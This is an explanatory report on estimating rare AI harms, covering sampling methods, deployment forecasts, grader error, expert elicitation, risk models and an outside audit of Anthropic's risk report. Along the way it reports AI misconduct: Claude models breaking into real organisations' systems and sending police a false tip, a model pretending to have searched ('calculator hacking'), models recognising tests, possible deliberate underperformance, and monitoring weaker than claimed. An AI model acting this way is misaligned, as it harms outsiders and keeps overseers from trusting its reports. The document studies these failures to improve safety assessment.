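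In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a narrower problem whose answer they could find by brute force. They asked how often random input would make a particular token a small language model's top choice. They ran 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, chose tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, and gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. With that many runs, ordinary sampling would almost always find no cases, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound of 4.6 × 10^−5, higher than any of the true probabilities.

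The most successful approach was importance sampling, in which the evaluator deliberately tests dangerous inputs more often and then corrects for it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a certain phrase occurs in one in 100,000 real conversations, and the evaluator puts it in half of 1,000 tests. Of those 500 tests, 50 produce harm, and the other 500 produce none. Each harm gets a weight equal to the phrase's real frequency divided by its test frequency, or 0.00001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.00002. The estimated rate is

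50 × 0.00002 ÷ 1,000 = 10^−6

Importance sampling works only if the evaluator has found inputs that cause harm. Wu and Hilton also tried methods that don't need such inputs. The better of these takes the model's internal state just before its output, splits it into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines each first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method was more accurate than ordinary sampling but less accurate than importance sampling.

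Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with a formula that penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates. An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. Before scoring, they adjusted each method's raw results using tokens whose true probabilities they knew. An evaluator of a real model would not know these probabilities, so could not make the same adjustment. Wu and Hilton's inputs were also strings of independently chosen tokens, which are far simpler than real conversations.

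*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into stages to estimate its probability. If one input in ten reaches the first danger level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on for six levels, the event has a probability of one in a million, but each stage is common enough to measure.

### Forecasts compared with real use

The most direct way to test a pre-release estimate is to compare it with what happens after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took real ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted how many replies showed each kind of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader examined the new model's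 real conversations.

The researchers' main test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, and they fixed their predictions before looking at the results. Across GPT-5.4 and two earlier releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

For GPT-5.4, a forecast that took much less work did about as well as the simulation. It assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more accurate for nine of the 20 categories, and the simulation's average score was no better. Many rates had hardly changed. The simulation was more useful for the 11 rates that had changed substantially, which are the ones a developer most needs to be warned about. It was more accurate for eight of them.

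The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their biggest errors to differences between the simulation and the real environment. They suspect the main cause was generating the simulated replies with a different software pipeline from the one that serves users, a problem they have since fixed. They calculate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulation had matched the real environment perfectly.

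They also handled zero counts by replacing every observed rate with the posterior mean under the Jeffreys prior above, (*K* + ½) ÷ (*N* + 1), where *K* is the number of cases and *N* the number of replies. Their simulation still cannot measure the rarest harms. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it.

Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. The average error was a factor of 2.4 using WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 using recent private data.

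### When the detector makes mistakes

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real harms it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless outputs it leaves unflagged. A specificity of 99% is good for common harms, but when harms are rare, the 1% of harmless outputs wrongly flagged can make the estimate far too high.

If 0.1% of 100,000 outputs are harmful, a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity will flag 90 of the 100 harmful outputs and 999 (1%) of the 99,900 harmless ones. The apparent harm rate is then 1,089 in 100,000, or 1.1%, about eleven times the true rate, and 92% of the flags are false.

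The general formula for the apparent rate *A* is

*A* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving it for the true rate gives the correction:

*p* = (*A* + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001, or 0.1%, as it should be.

The correction needs a very accurate figure for specificity. If the evaluator took specificity to be 99.1%, the formula would give a rate of 0.21%, twice the true rate. With 98.9%, it would give a negative rate. Measuring specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would require checking about 38,000 harmless outputs.

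Having people review everything the grader flags is usually better. They would read 1,089 outputs, confirm 90 harms, and divide by the sensitivity of 0.9 to estimate 100 harms in total. The grader's specificity then affects only how much they have to read. Sensitivity is harder to check, because the ten missed harms are scattered among 98,911 unflagged outputs. If a grader catches only half of all harms and finds none, the upper bound on the rate becomes 6 ÷ *n* instead of 3 ÷ *n*.

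OpenAI's graders must be far more specific than the one in this example. They flagged calculator hacking in only about 1.7 simulated replies per 100,000, so their false-positive rate cannot be higher than that. Their sensitivity is less certain. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, so if the graders missed half the cases each time, the forecast could look accurate even though the predicted and measured rates were both half the true ones.

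### Tests unlike real use

The rule of three covers only the kinds of situations that the evaluator tested. If the tests miss the situations that make up a share *q* of real use, the harm rate there could be anything up to 100%, and the overall upper bound rises from 3 ÷ *n* to about 3 ÷ *n* + *q*. With 10,000 tests that showed no harm and 0.1% of real use in untested kinds of situations, the bound rises from 300 to 1,300 harms per million uses.

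In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In a follow-up assessment that added a fourth incident, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and had no solution within its permitted scope.

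When Anthropic later built such a test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The behaviour was common in that rare situation. More tests of the old kind that found no harm would have lowered the calculated bound without making it more accurate.

Models may also behave differently during a test because they recognise it as one. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to identify evaluations from transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every type of traditional test as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The share for their simulated conversations was much closer to that for real ones, which is a strong argument for using simulated conversations.

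Waymo's record is similarly limited. Its cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026), so the results are weak evidence about how they would perform on country roads.

### Cases that are not independent

The bound comes from multiplying 1 − *p* by itself *n* times, which is valid only if the tests are independent. Evaluators often write a few scenarios and vary the wording. Suppose 10,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios with 100 versions each. If every version of a scenario gives the same result, the evaluator has only 100 independent tests, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%.

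When test results are partly dependent, a standard approximation divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of versions per scenario and *r* is the correlation between their results. With 100 versions per scenario, even a correlation of 0.1 reduces 10,000 tests to the equivalent of about 920 independent tests and raises the upper bound on the harm rate to 0.33%.

Observed harms can be dependent too. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs. Four of those runs were repeats of one evaluation and attacked the same target. All seven took place in exercises that came from one outside partner and had the same kind of configuration error. An analyst could count these as seven harmful runs, four incidents or a single failure, depending on what they want to predict.

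The choice of denominator matters even more. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought the model could have reached the internet. It later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same three plus the fourth. Three in 141,000 is about 2,500 times four in 481 million. The smaller group is better for estimating what models do when a cybersecurity test accidentally connects them to the internet, since models had no such opportunity in most of the 481 million runs.

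### Harms noticed late or never

Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident because it did not include the group of transcripts that contained it. The incident dated from January 2026, and the company found it in August, while gathering material for an outside investigation.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported more unintended actions by Claude on real websites. These included exploiting software flaws, submitting forms and bypassing restrictions on data, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.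 The police, whose system had marked the tip as spam, called the delay "unacceptable".

A delay like this makes a new model look safer than it is. Suppose harms happen at a steady rate and each is discovered exactly 72 days later, as this one was. Ninety days after release, the developer would know only about harms from the first 18 days. Dividing their number by all 90 days of use would give a fifth of the true rate. Dividing by the use in those 18 days would correct this, but requires knowing the usual delay, which soon after release can be measured only from harms that were discovered quickly.

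Analysts need to estimate what share of harms goes unreported. American road-safety officials estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, and Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for this. The adjusted benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo's cars, a reduction of 82%. If Waymo makes the adjustment by dividing the reported rate by 0.68, the unadjusted benchmark would be 2.56, and the reduction would still be large, at 74%.

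Nobody has a comparable figure for AI incidents. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* cites an expert who suspects that leading companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed. Until someone can estimate the share of incidents that are missing, a count of confirmed incidents is a lower bound on the total, even if a company publishes it as an estimate.

Comparing two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed. In a made-up example, the first search finds 20 incidents, the second finds 15, and 10 appear in both, so the first found two-thirds of the second's incidents. If it also found two-thirds of all incidents, there were 30 in total. The searches found 25 different incidents between them, so about five remain. The calculation assumes that an incident missed by one search is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second.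 Anthropic's two searches don't meet that condition, because the company designed the second after studying what the first had found and missed. If both searches rely on signs such as web addresses in a transcript, both will miss harms that leave no such signs, and the estimated total will be too low.

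## Using expert judgement and risk models when tests do not settle the figure

When tests show no harm and nobody knows how many incidents are missing from the records, officials still have to judge how dangerous a model is. They usually ask specialists, either for one overall probability or for the inputs to a larger calculation. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for collecting these judgements. It exists because people tend to be overconfident when they estimate probabilities informally, and groups tend to follow whoever speaks first.

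### The IDEA protocol

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, uses the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) to estimate how much AI helps cybercriminals. Each expert first studies the background material alone and writes down an estimate with reasons. A facilitator then summarises the answers and leads a discussion of the largest disagreements. Afterwards each expert makes a second estimate, which can be the same as the first, and the facilitator combines the new estimates without requiring the experts to agree.

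For each quantity, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are (from 50% to 100%) that the range contains the true value. The expert gives the extremes first to avoid settling on a best guess and then adding a token margin on either side.

Since experts choose their own confidence levels, the facilitator has to convert their ranges to the same level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 10%, and they are 70% confident that the true figure is between 5% and 20%. A common rule for getting a 90% range is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 90 ÷ 70, which gives 3.6% to 22.9%.

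How the facilitator combines the answers matters most when experts disagree by orders of magnitude. If three experts say 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% (invented figures), the median is 0.1% and the mean is 3.4%. Using the median limits the effect of one careless answer, but it equally limits the effect of one expert who has noticed a real danger.

Combining the answers can also hide disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a large survey of AI forecasts, found that about half of the variance came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts. A facilitator who reported only a typical expert's uncertainty would leave out the second half and make the interval about 30% too narrow. Murray and colleagues avoid this by picking one expert at random for each simulated outcome and using that expert's values throughout.

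The procedure is slow. One of their risk models can take each expert up to a month of part-time work.

### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Murray and colleagues use IDEA with equal weights for every expert. The mathematician Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions, whose answers the facilitator knows but the experts do not.

For each calibration question, the expert gives a low value, a median and a high value. The true answer should have a 5% chance of falling below the low value and a 5% chance of exceeding the high one. If the expert judges uncertainty well, then over 20 questions about one true answer should fall below the low value, nine between the low value and the median, nine between the median and the high value, and one above the high value.

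The expert's accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, deviate from this pattern at least as much as the expert did. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, since anyone can be right by giving a range too wide to be useful. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.

In the invented example below, three experts estimate the chance that a certain kind of cyberattack succeeds.

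| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four bands (ideal: 1, 9, 9, 1) | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6, 4, 4, 6 |
| Accuracy score | 0.97 | 0.105 | 0.000001 |
| Information score | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Weight | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| Estimated chance of success | 12% | 6% | 3% |

The simple average of the estimates is 7%. The weighted average is 0.86 × 12 + 0.14 × 6 = 11.2%. Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but 12 of the 20 true answers fell outside them when only about two should have, so C's low estimate no longer counts. (Cooke's full method combines the experts' whole distributions, not just their best guesses.)

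The method assumes that experts who are accurate on the calibration questions will also be accurate on the question of interest. For AI risk, the facilitator can ask about benchmark scores or laboratory trials, but nobody has AI-assisted epidemics with known probabilities to test the experts on. Two studies of forecasters suggest that the experts' weights might not change much.

### How experts have done on AI

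In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Some were domain experts and the others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of accurate forecasts. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares with the forecasts. These are the average probabilities that each group gave to four AI results that occurred:

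| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results are closely related, because faster progress than expected would produce all of them, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. If they had been independent, the experts' figures would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000.

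Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the recent trend. The median forecast of the whole group was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

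The institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risk. Weighting the tournament's long-term forecasts by short-term accuracy would therefore have changed them very little.

A second study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025), asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virus experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

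By the experts' own conditional forecast, then, the relevant figure was already five times the headline one. But experts who learned how early the result came might instead have decided that the test was a weaker sign of danger than they had thought. A later survey gives some support to this possibility. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters after August 2025, when the capability already existed. The forecasters' median for a slightly broader kind of outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. They were a different group, however, so the comparison is only suggestive.

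The main purpose of that survey was to predict the results of a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks relevant to building a virus. Of these, 76 could use only the internet and 77 could also use language models. The median forecaster expected 12% of the first group and 27% of the second to complete all three core tasks. Five people in the first group (6.6%) and four in the second (5.2%) did so. With so few successes, the trial does not rule out a modest benefit from the models, but the 95% upper bound for the second group's completion rate is about 12%, so the forecast of 27% was clearly too high.

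Virologists did worst, with a median forecast of 40% for the group with language models, against 16% for superforecasters. The trial also allows a rough check of Cooke's idea. The 15 most accurate forecasters put the outbreak risk at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all forecasters. The difference is noticeable but small compared with the spread of forecasts, the middle half of which ran from 0.005% to 1%.

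In spring 2026, a panel of experts and superforecasters estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. AGI meant a system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives this century, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. The expert figures therefore imply an unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 of about 40%, not 50%.

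The panel also rated twice, on a ten-point scale, how important AI will be by 2040. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

One of the panel's short-term forecasts was nearly reached while the survey was still open. METR measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model, which meant that 84% of the expected increase had occurred in 18 days.

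### Whether the errors lean one way

| Forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | AI's effect or ability was |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches top virologists on a test | After 2030 | By April 2025 | Underestimated |
| Longest task at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Probably underestimated |
| Novices with language models who complete the laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% | Overestimated |

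Forecasts of what AI can do have mostly been too low. Murphy and colleagues' panel gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems. Spread evenly over the years, that is about 6% a year. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems in September 2026, Live Science reported that month in "Why would you ruin your career?".

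The tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, however, so they were not cautious about all new inventions. For 2024, the median expert expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Forecasts for AGI have also moved in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) describes how three researchers from the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025 and two of them moved theirs earlier in 2026.

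The laboratory trial suggests that experts, who have underestimated progress on benchmarks, may overestimate what AI lets untrained people do. This is a single trial of models from mid-2025, and it is much weaker evidence than the repeated benchmark surprises. But if further trials confirm it, the two errors partly cancel in an estimate of harm, because a dangerous capability arrives sooner than expected but helps attackers less than expected. A single overall probability hides both errors, which is a reason to estimate separately when a capability will arrive and how much it will help attackers.

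### Splitting a scenario into steps

A risk model makes this separation. For misuse of AI, Murray and colleagues calculate

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per success

The modellers first choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method. Their classifications for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so they keep a small set, guided by past incidents and by where AI seems likely to help most. They then split the chance of success into steps, such as gaining access to a network and running malicious code on it. Experts estimate the chance of completing each step, assuming the earlier ones succeeded.

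The first set of estimates describes attackers who make little or no use of AI. To add the effect of AI, the researchers link each step to a benchmark. For many steps this is Cybench, a collection of hacking exercises that records how long the fastest human team took on each. The researchers ask the experts to imagine a model that can reliably solve a particular exercise but nothing harder, and to estimate the attackers' chance of completing the step with that model's help. The experts answer for about five exercises of increasing difficulty, which gives a curve of the attackers' chance of success against exercise difficulty.

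In an invented example, the experts put the chance at 20% for one exercise and 35% for a harder one. If the hardest exercise a new model can solve falls halfway between the two, the researchers can read 27.5% off the curve without reconvening the experts. Once models can solve every exercise, the curve has no further points, so the researchers need a harder benchmark.

This link is the weakest part of the method because the experts have to infer from one exercise how useful a model would be in a real attack. The laboratory trial showed that such inferences can be far off. Models had matched top virologists on a written test, but novices with access to several models of that period did no better at lab work than novices without them.

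Murray and colleagues tried to check their starting estimates by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three, and suggested 60% for a step whose probability they had raised from 50% to 85%. This is encouraging, but they tested only one person, who knew that some values might be false. The result also shows only that the expert and the researchers had similar views, and the researchers described the source material for these estimates as weak.

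### Why multiplying the most likely values gives too little

Once the researchers have an estimated range for each input, they use Monte Carlo simulation to get a range for the total. A computer draws a random value from each input's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The results show how often the total is small, moderate or very large.

A small version needs only an ordinary die. In this invented scenario, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, each attempt has three steps, and each success costs the victim $2 million. For each step, a roll of 1 gives the low value, 2 to 5 the most likely value, and 6 the high value.

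| Step | Low | Most likely | High | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 2% | 10% | 60% | 17% |
| Avoid detection | 5% | 20% | 65% | 25% |
| Lock the victim's files and backups | 10% | 30% | 80% | 35% |

The mean is (low + 4 × most likely + high) ÷ 6. The same formula gives the mean of the PERT distribution, a smooth curve that Murray and colleagues fit to quantities such as the number of attempts.

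Multiplying the three most likely values gives a success rate of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6%, or $12 million of harm a year. When the inputs are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means, so the expected success rate is 0.17 × 0.25 × 0.35 ≈ 1.5%. The expected harm is about $30 million a year, two and a half times the first estimate.

The difference arises because each estimate could be too low by a wider margin than it could be too high. The chance of getting into the network can be 50 percentage points above its most likely value but only 8 below. Of the 216 possible combinations of three rolls, 13 (6%) give a success rate above 5%, and these contribute 43% of the expected harm.

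In this example, 0.6% is still both the median and the most common result, so it is wrong only as a measure of expected harm.

### When the steps rise and fall together

Rolling a separate die for each step assumes the errors are independent, which is doubtful for AI. A model that is unexpectedly good at writing malicious code is probably also good at avoiding detection, and in that case all three estimates would be too low at once.

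The extreme version uses one roll for all three steps. They then all take their low values with a chance of 1 in 6, their most likely values with a chance of 4 in 6, and their high values with a chance of 1 in 6:

(0.01% + 4 × 0.6% + 31.2%) ÷ 6 = 5.6%

| | Median success rate | Expected success rate | Expected annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely values only | 0.6% | – | $12 million |
| Independent steps | 0.6% | 1.5% | $30 million |
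| Perfectly correlated steps | 0.6% | 5.6% | $112 million |

The expected harm almost quadruples, although the median and the estimate for each step stay the same. Real correlations would be weaker than this, and some could be negative. For example, if the quickest ways into a network were also the easiest to detect, the expected harm would fall below $30 million.

Modelling correlations between inputs properly requires many more estimates. Five inputs have ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten inputs have 45 (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). Most current models assume that inputs are independent. Murray and colleagues capture part of the effect by drawing all the values in each simulated outcome from the same expert, so that a pessimist's high estimates stay together. But they do not account for the possibility that more criminals would try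 an attack once it became easier, which would also raise the expected harm.

Benchmark results can also introduce a shared error. If evaluators failed to elicit a model's full ability, or if the model deliberately performed badly, the estimate for every step linked to those results would be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to outweigh any other input once a risk model includes it.

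Two more simplifications lower their totals. They leave out routes to success that nobody thought to model, and their ranges cover uncertainty about average harm but not the variation between attacks. They therefore probably understate the risk from rare, enormous losses, and they advise modelling such losses separately.

Splitting a scenario into more steps does not necessarily improve the estimate. Suppose an attack has ten steps, each with a true 90% chance of success, and the experts cautiously say 80% for each. The attack's true chance of success is 35%, but multiplying the experts' estimates gives 11%. A single estimate of the whole attack might well have been closer.

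### What the EU's Code of Practice accepts

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies that sign the EU's voluntary code should assess systemic risk. Signatories must model how each risk could lead to harm and estimate its probability and severity, using methods that are at least state of the art. The code does not define that standard, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what it would be.

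The estimate itself can take almost any form. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, list what the code accepts:

- a score, such as "moderate" or "critical"
- a matrix in words, such as an unlikely event with a high impact
- a matrix in numbers, with a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros
- a probability distribution, or another adequate format

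A company could therefore run the simulation above and publish its distribution, or just publish the word "moderate". Either format would be acceptable. Ziosi, who helped lead the drafting of the code, and colleagues now list the lack of guidance on how to present these estimates as an open problem.

Signatories divide each risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and must also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution and may draw on surveys and other companies' forecasts, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

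Given the experts' record, a single date would be a poor way to meet this requirement. A company that needs a year to build the safeguards for the next tier needs to know its chance of reaching that tier within a year. For example, a company's median date might be three years away, even though it sees a 15% chance of reaching the tier in the next 12 months. A regulator who saw only the median would think the company had plenty of time to build the safeguards.

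The code partly allows for such errors by requiring companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues say the margin should cover improvements to a model after its assessment, tests that fail to show what it can do, and safeguards that people bypass. A margin is easier to check when the estimate is a number, because the gap between labels such as "moderate" and "critical" has no defined size.

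### False precision

Critics of quantified AI risk argue that a figure such as 1.5% looks like a measurement when it is mostly opinion. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and mislead people who use them to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate money. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, add that estimates for rare catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may give a range too broad to show whether a risk is acceptable. They recommend supplementing the estimates with qualitative assessments.

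Supporters answer that someone who rates a risk as "unlikely" is also guessing, but without stating the number. Two assessors could both choose that word when one means 1 in 10 and the other 1 in 1,000. For a harm of €1 billion, those are expected losses of €100 million and €1 million, yet neither assessor would notice the disagreement. Murray and colleagues also argue that words are hard to prove wrong. A prediction of "significant" damage fits almost any outcome, but if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, the modellers know they have to look for an error.

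Numerical bands only partly solve this problem. A cell covering a probability of 1–10% and damage of €100 million to €1 billion includes expected losses from €1 million to €100 million. The bands can also rank risks in the wrong order. A 9% chance of losing €900 million falls in this cell and has an expected loss of €81 million. An 11% chance of losing €110 million ranks higher because it falls in a higher probability band and the same damage band, but its expected loss is about €12 million.

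The supporters are right that a rating contains the same guesses, and that the remedy for false precision is to publish the range along with the number, though this does not make the guesses any better. In Parry and colleagues' survey, the middle half of the forecasts covered a 200-fold range. If a regulator had set the limit for acceptable risk at 0.1% a year, the median forecast of 0.3% would exceed it, but more than a quarter of the forecasters would put the risk well below it. Publishing the range would show the regulator that the experts have not settled whether the risk is acceptable, which neither "0.3%" nor "moderate" would show.

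Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, find that safety-critical industries combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for the worst outcomes. A system must meet these requirements whatever its estimated risk. This is difficult for AI because developers do not design a model's inner workings part by part and so can offer few guarantees about its behaviour.

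Experts' estimates of how much a measure reduces a risk may be more reliable than their estimates of the risk itself. In the biological study, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against prompts designed to defeat safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Even if both figures were ten times too high, the measures would still remove about two-thirds of the risk.

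### Language models as stand-in experts

Few people know both AI and a field such as virology or cybersecurity well, and their time is expensive. Murray and colleagues therefore tried using a language model to make the estimates. They wrote profiles of five cybersecurity specialists, had the model answer as each one, and averaged the results. In the prompts, they told the model to set the lowest and highest plausible values before choosing an estimate, and that it had been overconfident in the past.

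The results were at least consistent. The estimated chance of a successful attack rose when the attackers' AI could solve harder exercises, and it changed in the expected direction when the researchers made the attackers or the defences stronger. For AI systems with scores on both Cybench and a second benchmark of similar skills, the estimates based on each benchmark differed by at most 3.6 percentage points.

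None of this shows that the estimates are accurate. The model's answers were close to those of one of two groups of human experts, but nobody knows which group was right. On another risk model, it estimated that an AI able to solve all of Cybench would help attackers considerably less than the human experts estimated.

Five profiles also share the same training, so they can't be treated as five independent experts. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8 (an invented figure), they count as 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent experts, under the correction used earlier for repeated test scenarios. Their close agreement would then provide almost no evidence.

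Jackson and colleagues also note that using language models to estimate AI risk is circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose danger is being assessed. A model that could tell it was estimating the risk of systems like itself might give biased answers. Policymakers may also be less willing to accept a machine's judgement, even if it is accurate. Language models seem most useful for drafting many initial estimates, so that human experts can focus on those that most affect the total.

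### Problems that remain open

Jackson, Murray and colleagues based their list of open problems partly on a workshop with 22 experts. One problem is that a risk model covering a few scenarios leaves out every other way harm could happen, so the workshop participants suggested that many current methods in effect give lower bounds on risk. A lower bound is enough to decide which safeguard to build first, but declaring an AI model safe requires an upper bound.

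Most risk models also describe a single moment. Attackers and defenders adapt, sometimes within one attack, and a model that included their reactions would need many more uncertain inputs. The participants favoured building several risk models and comparing them. If all the models rank the same safeguard first, a regulator can rely on that ranking even when their estimates of total risk differ widely.

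Validation is the hardest problem. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the catastrophes in AI risk models have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Researchers can instead test single steps, as in the laboratory trial. Its result gave forecasters a reason to revise one input, though it did not show the true probability of an outbreak. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved closer together, which could be because of the new evidence or just because they had seen each other's forecasts.

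The participants did not agree on how often modellers should update their estimates, but most thought that important new evidence should trigger a revision regardless of schedule. This requires modellers to record the assumptions behind each input, so that they can tell which ones a new result contradicts. Under this rule, o3's virology score would have prompted a review of the 0.3% estimate before its publication in July 2025.

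## How outside auditors check a developer's risk estimate

Developers also publish estimates of the risk from their own models, and they have an interest in the answer. An outside auditor can check whether the evidence supports the estimate. METR has reviewed Anthropic's estimates at least five times since October 2025, with very different amounts of access.

### METR's review of October 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" for the models the company had on 15 July. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer did not intend.

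Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. Another is that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Others concern how much safeguards would limit the harm. The report includes a review by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so its review is hardly an outside check.

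*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of the argument in that section. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, which contains material withheld from the public, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the evidence Anthropic described supported its claims, but did not search the company's logs or run new tests. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and METR's small changes in response to the company's comments did not affect any conclusion.

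The auditors' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some of the withheld examples, they also thought that Anthropic's monitoring, an important safeguard, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

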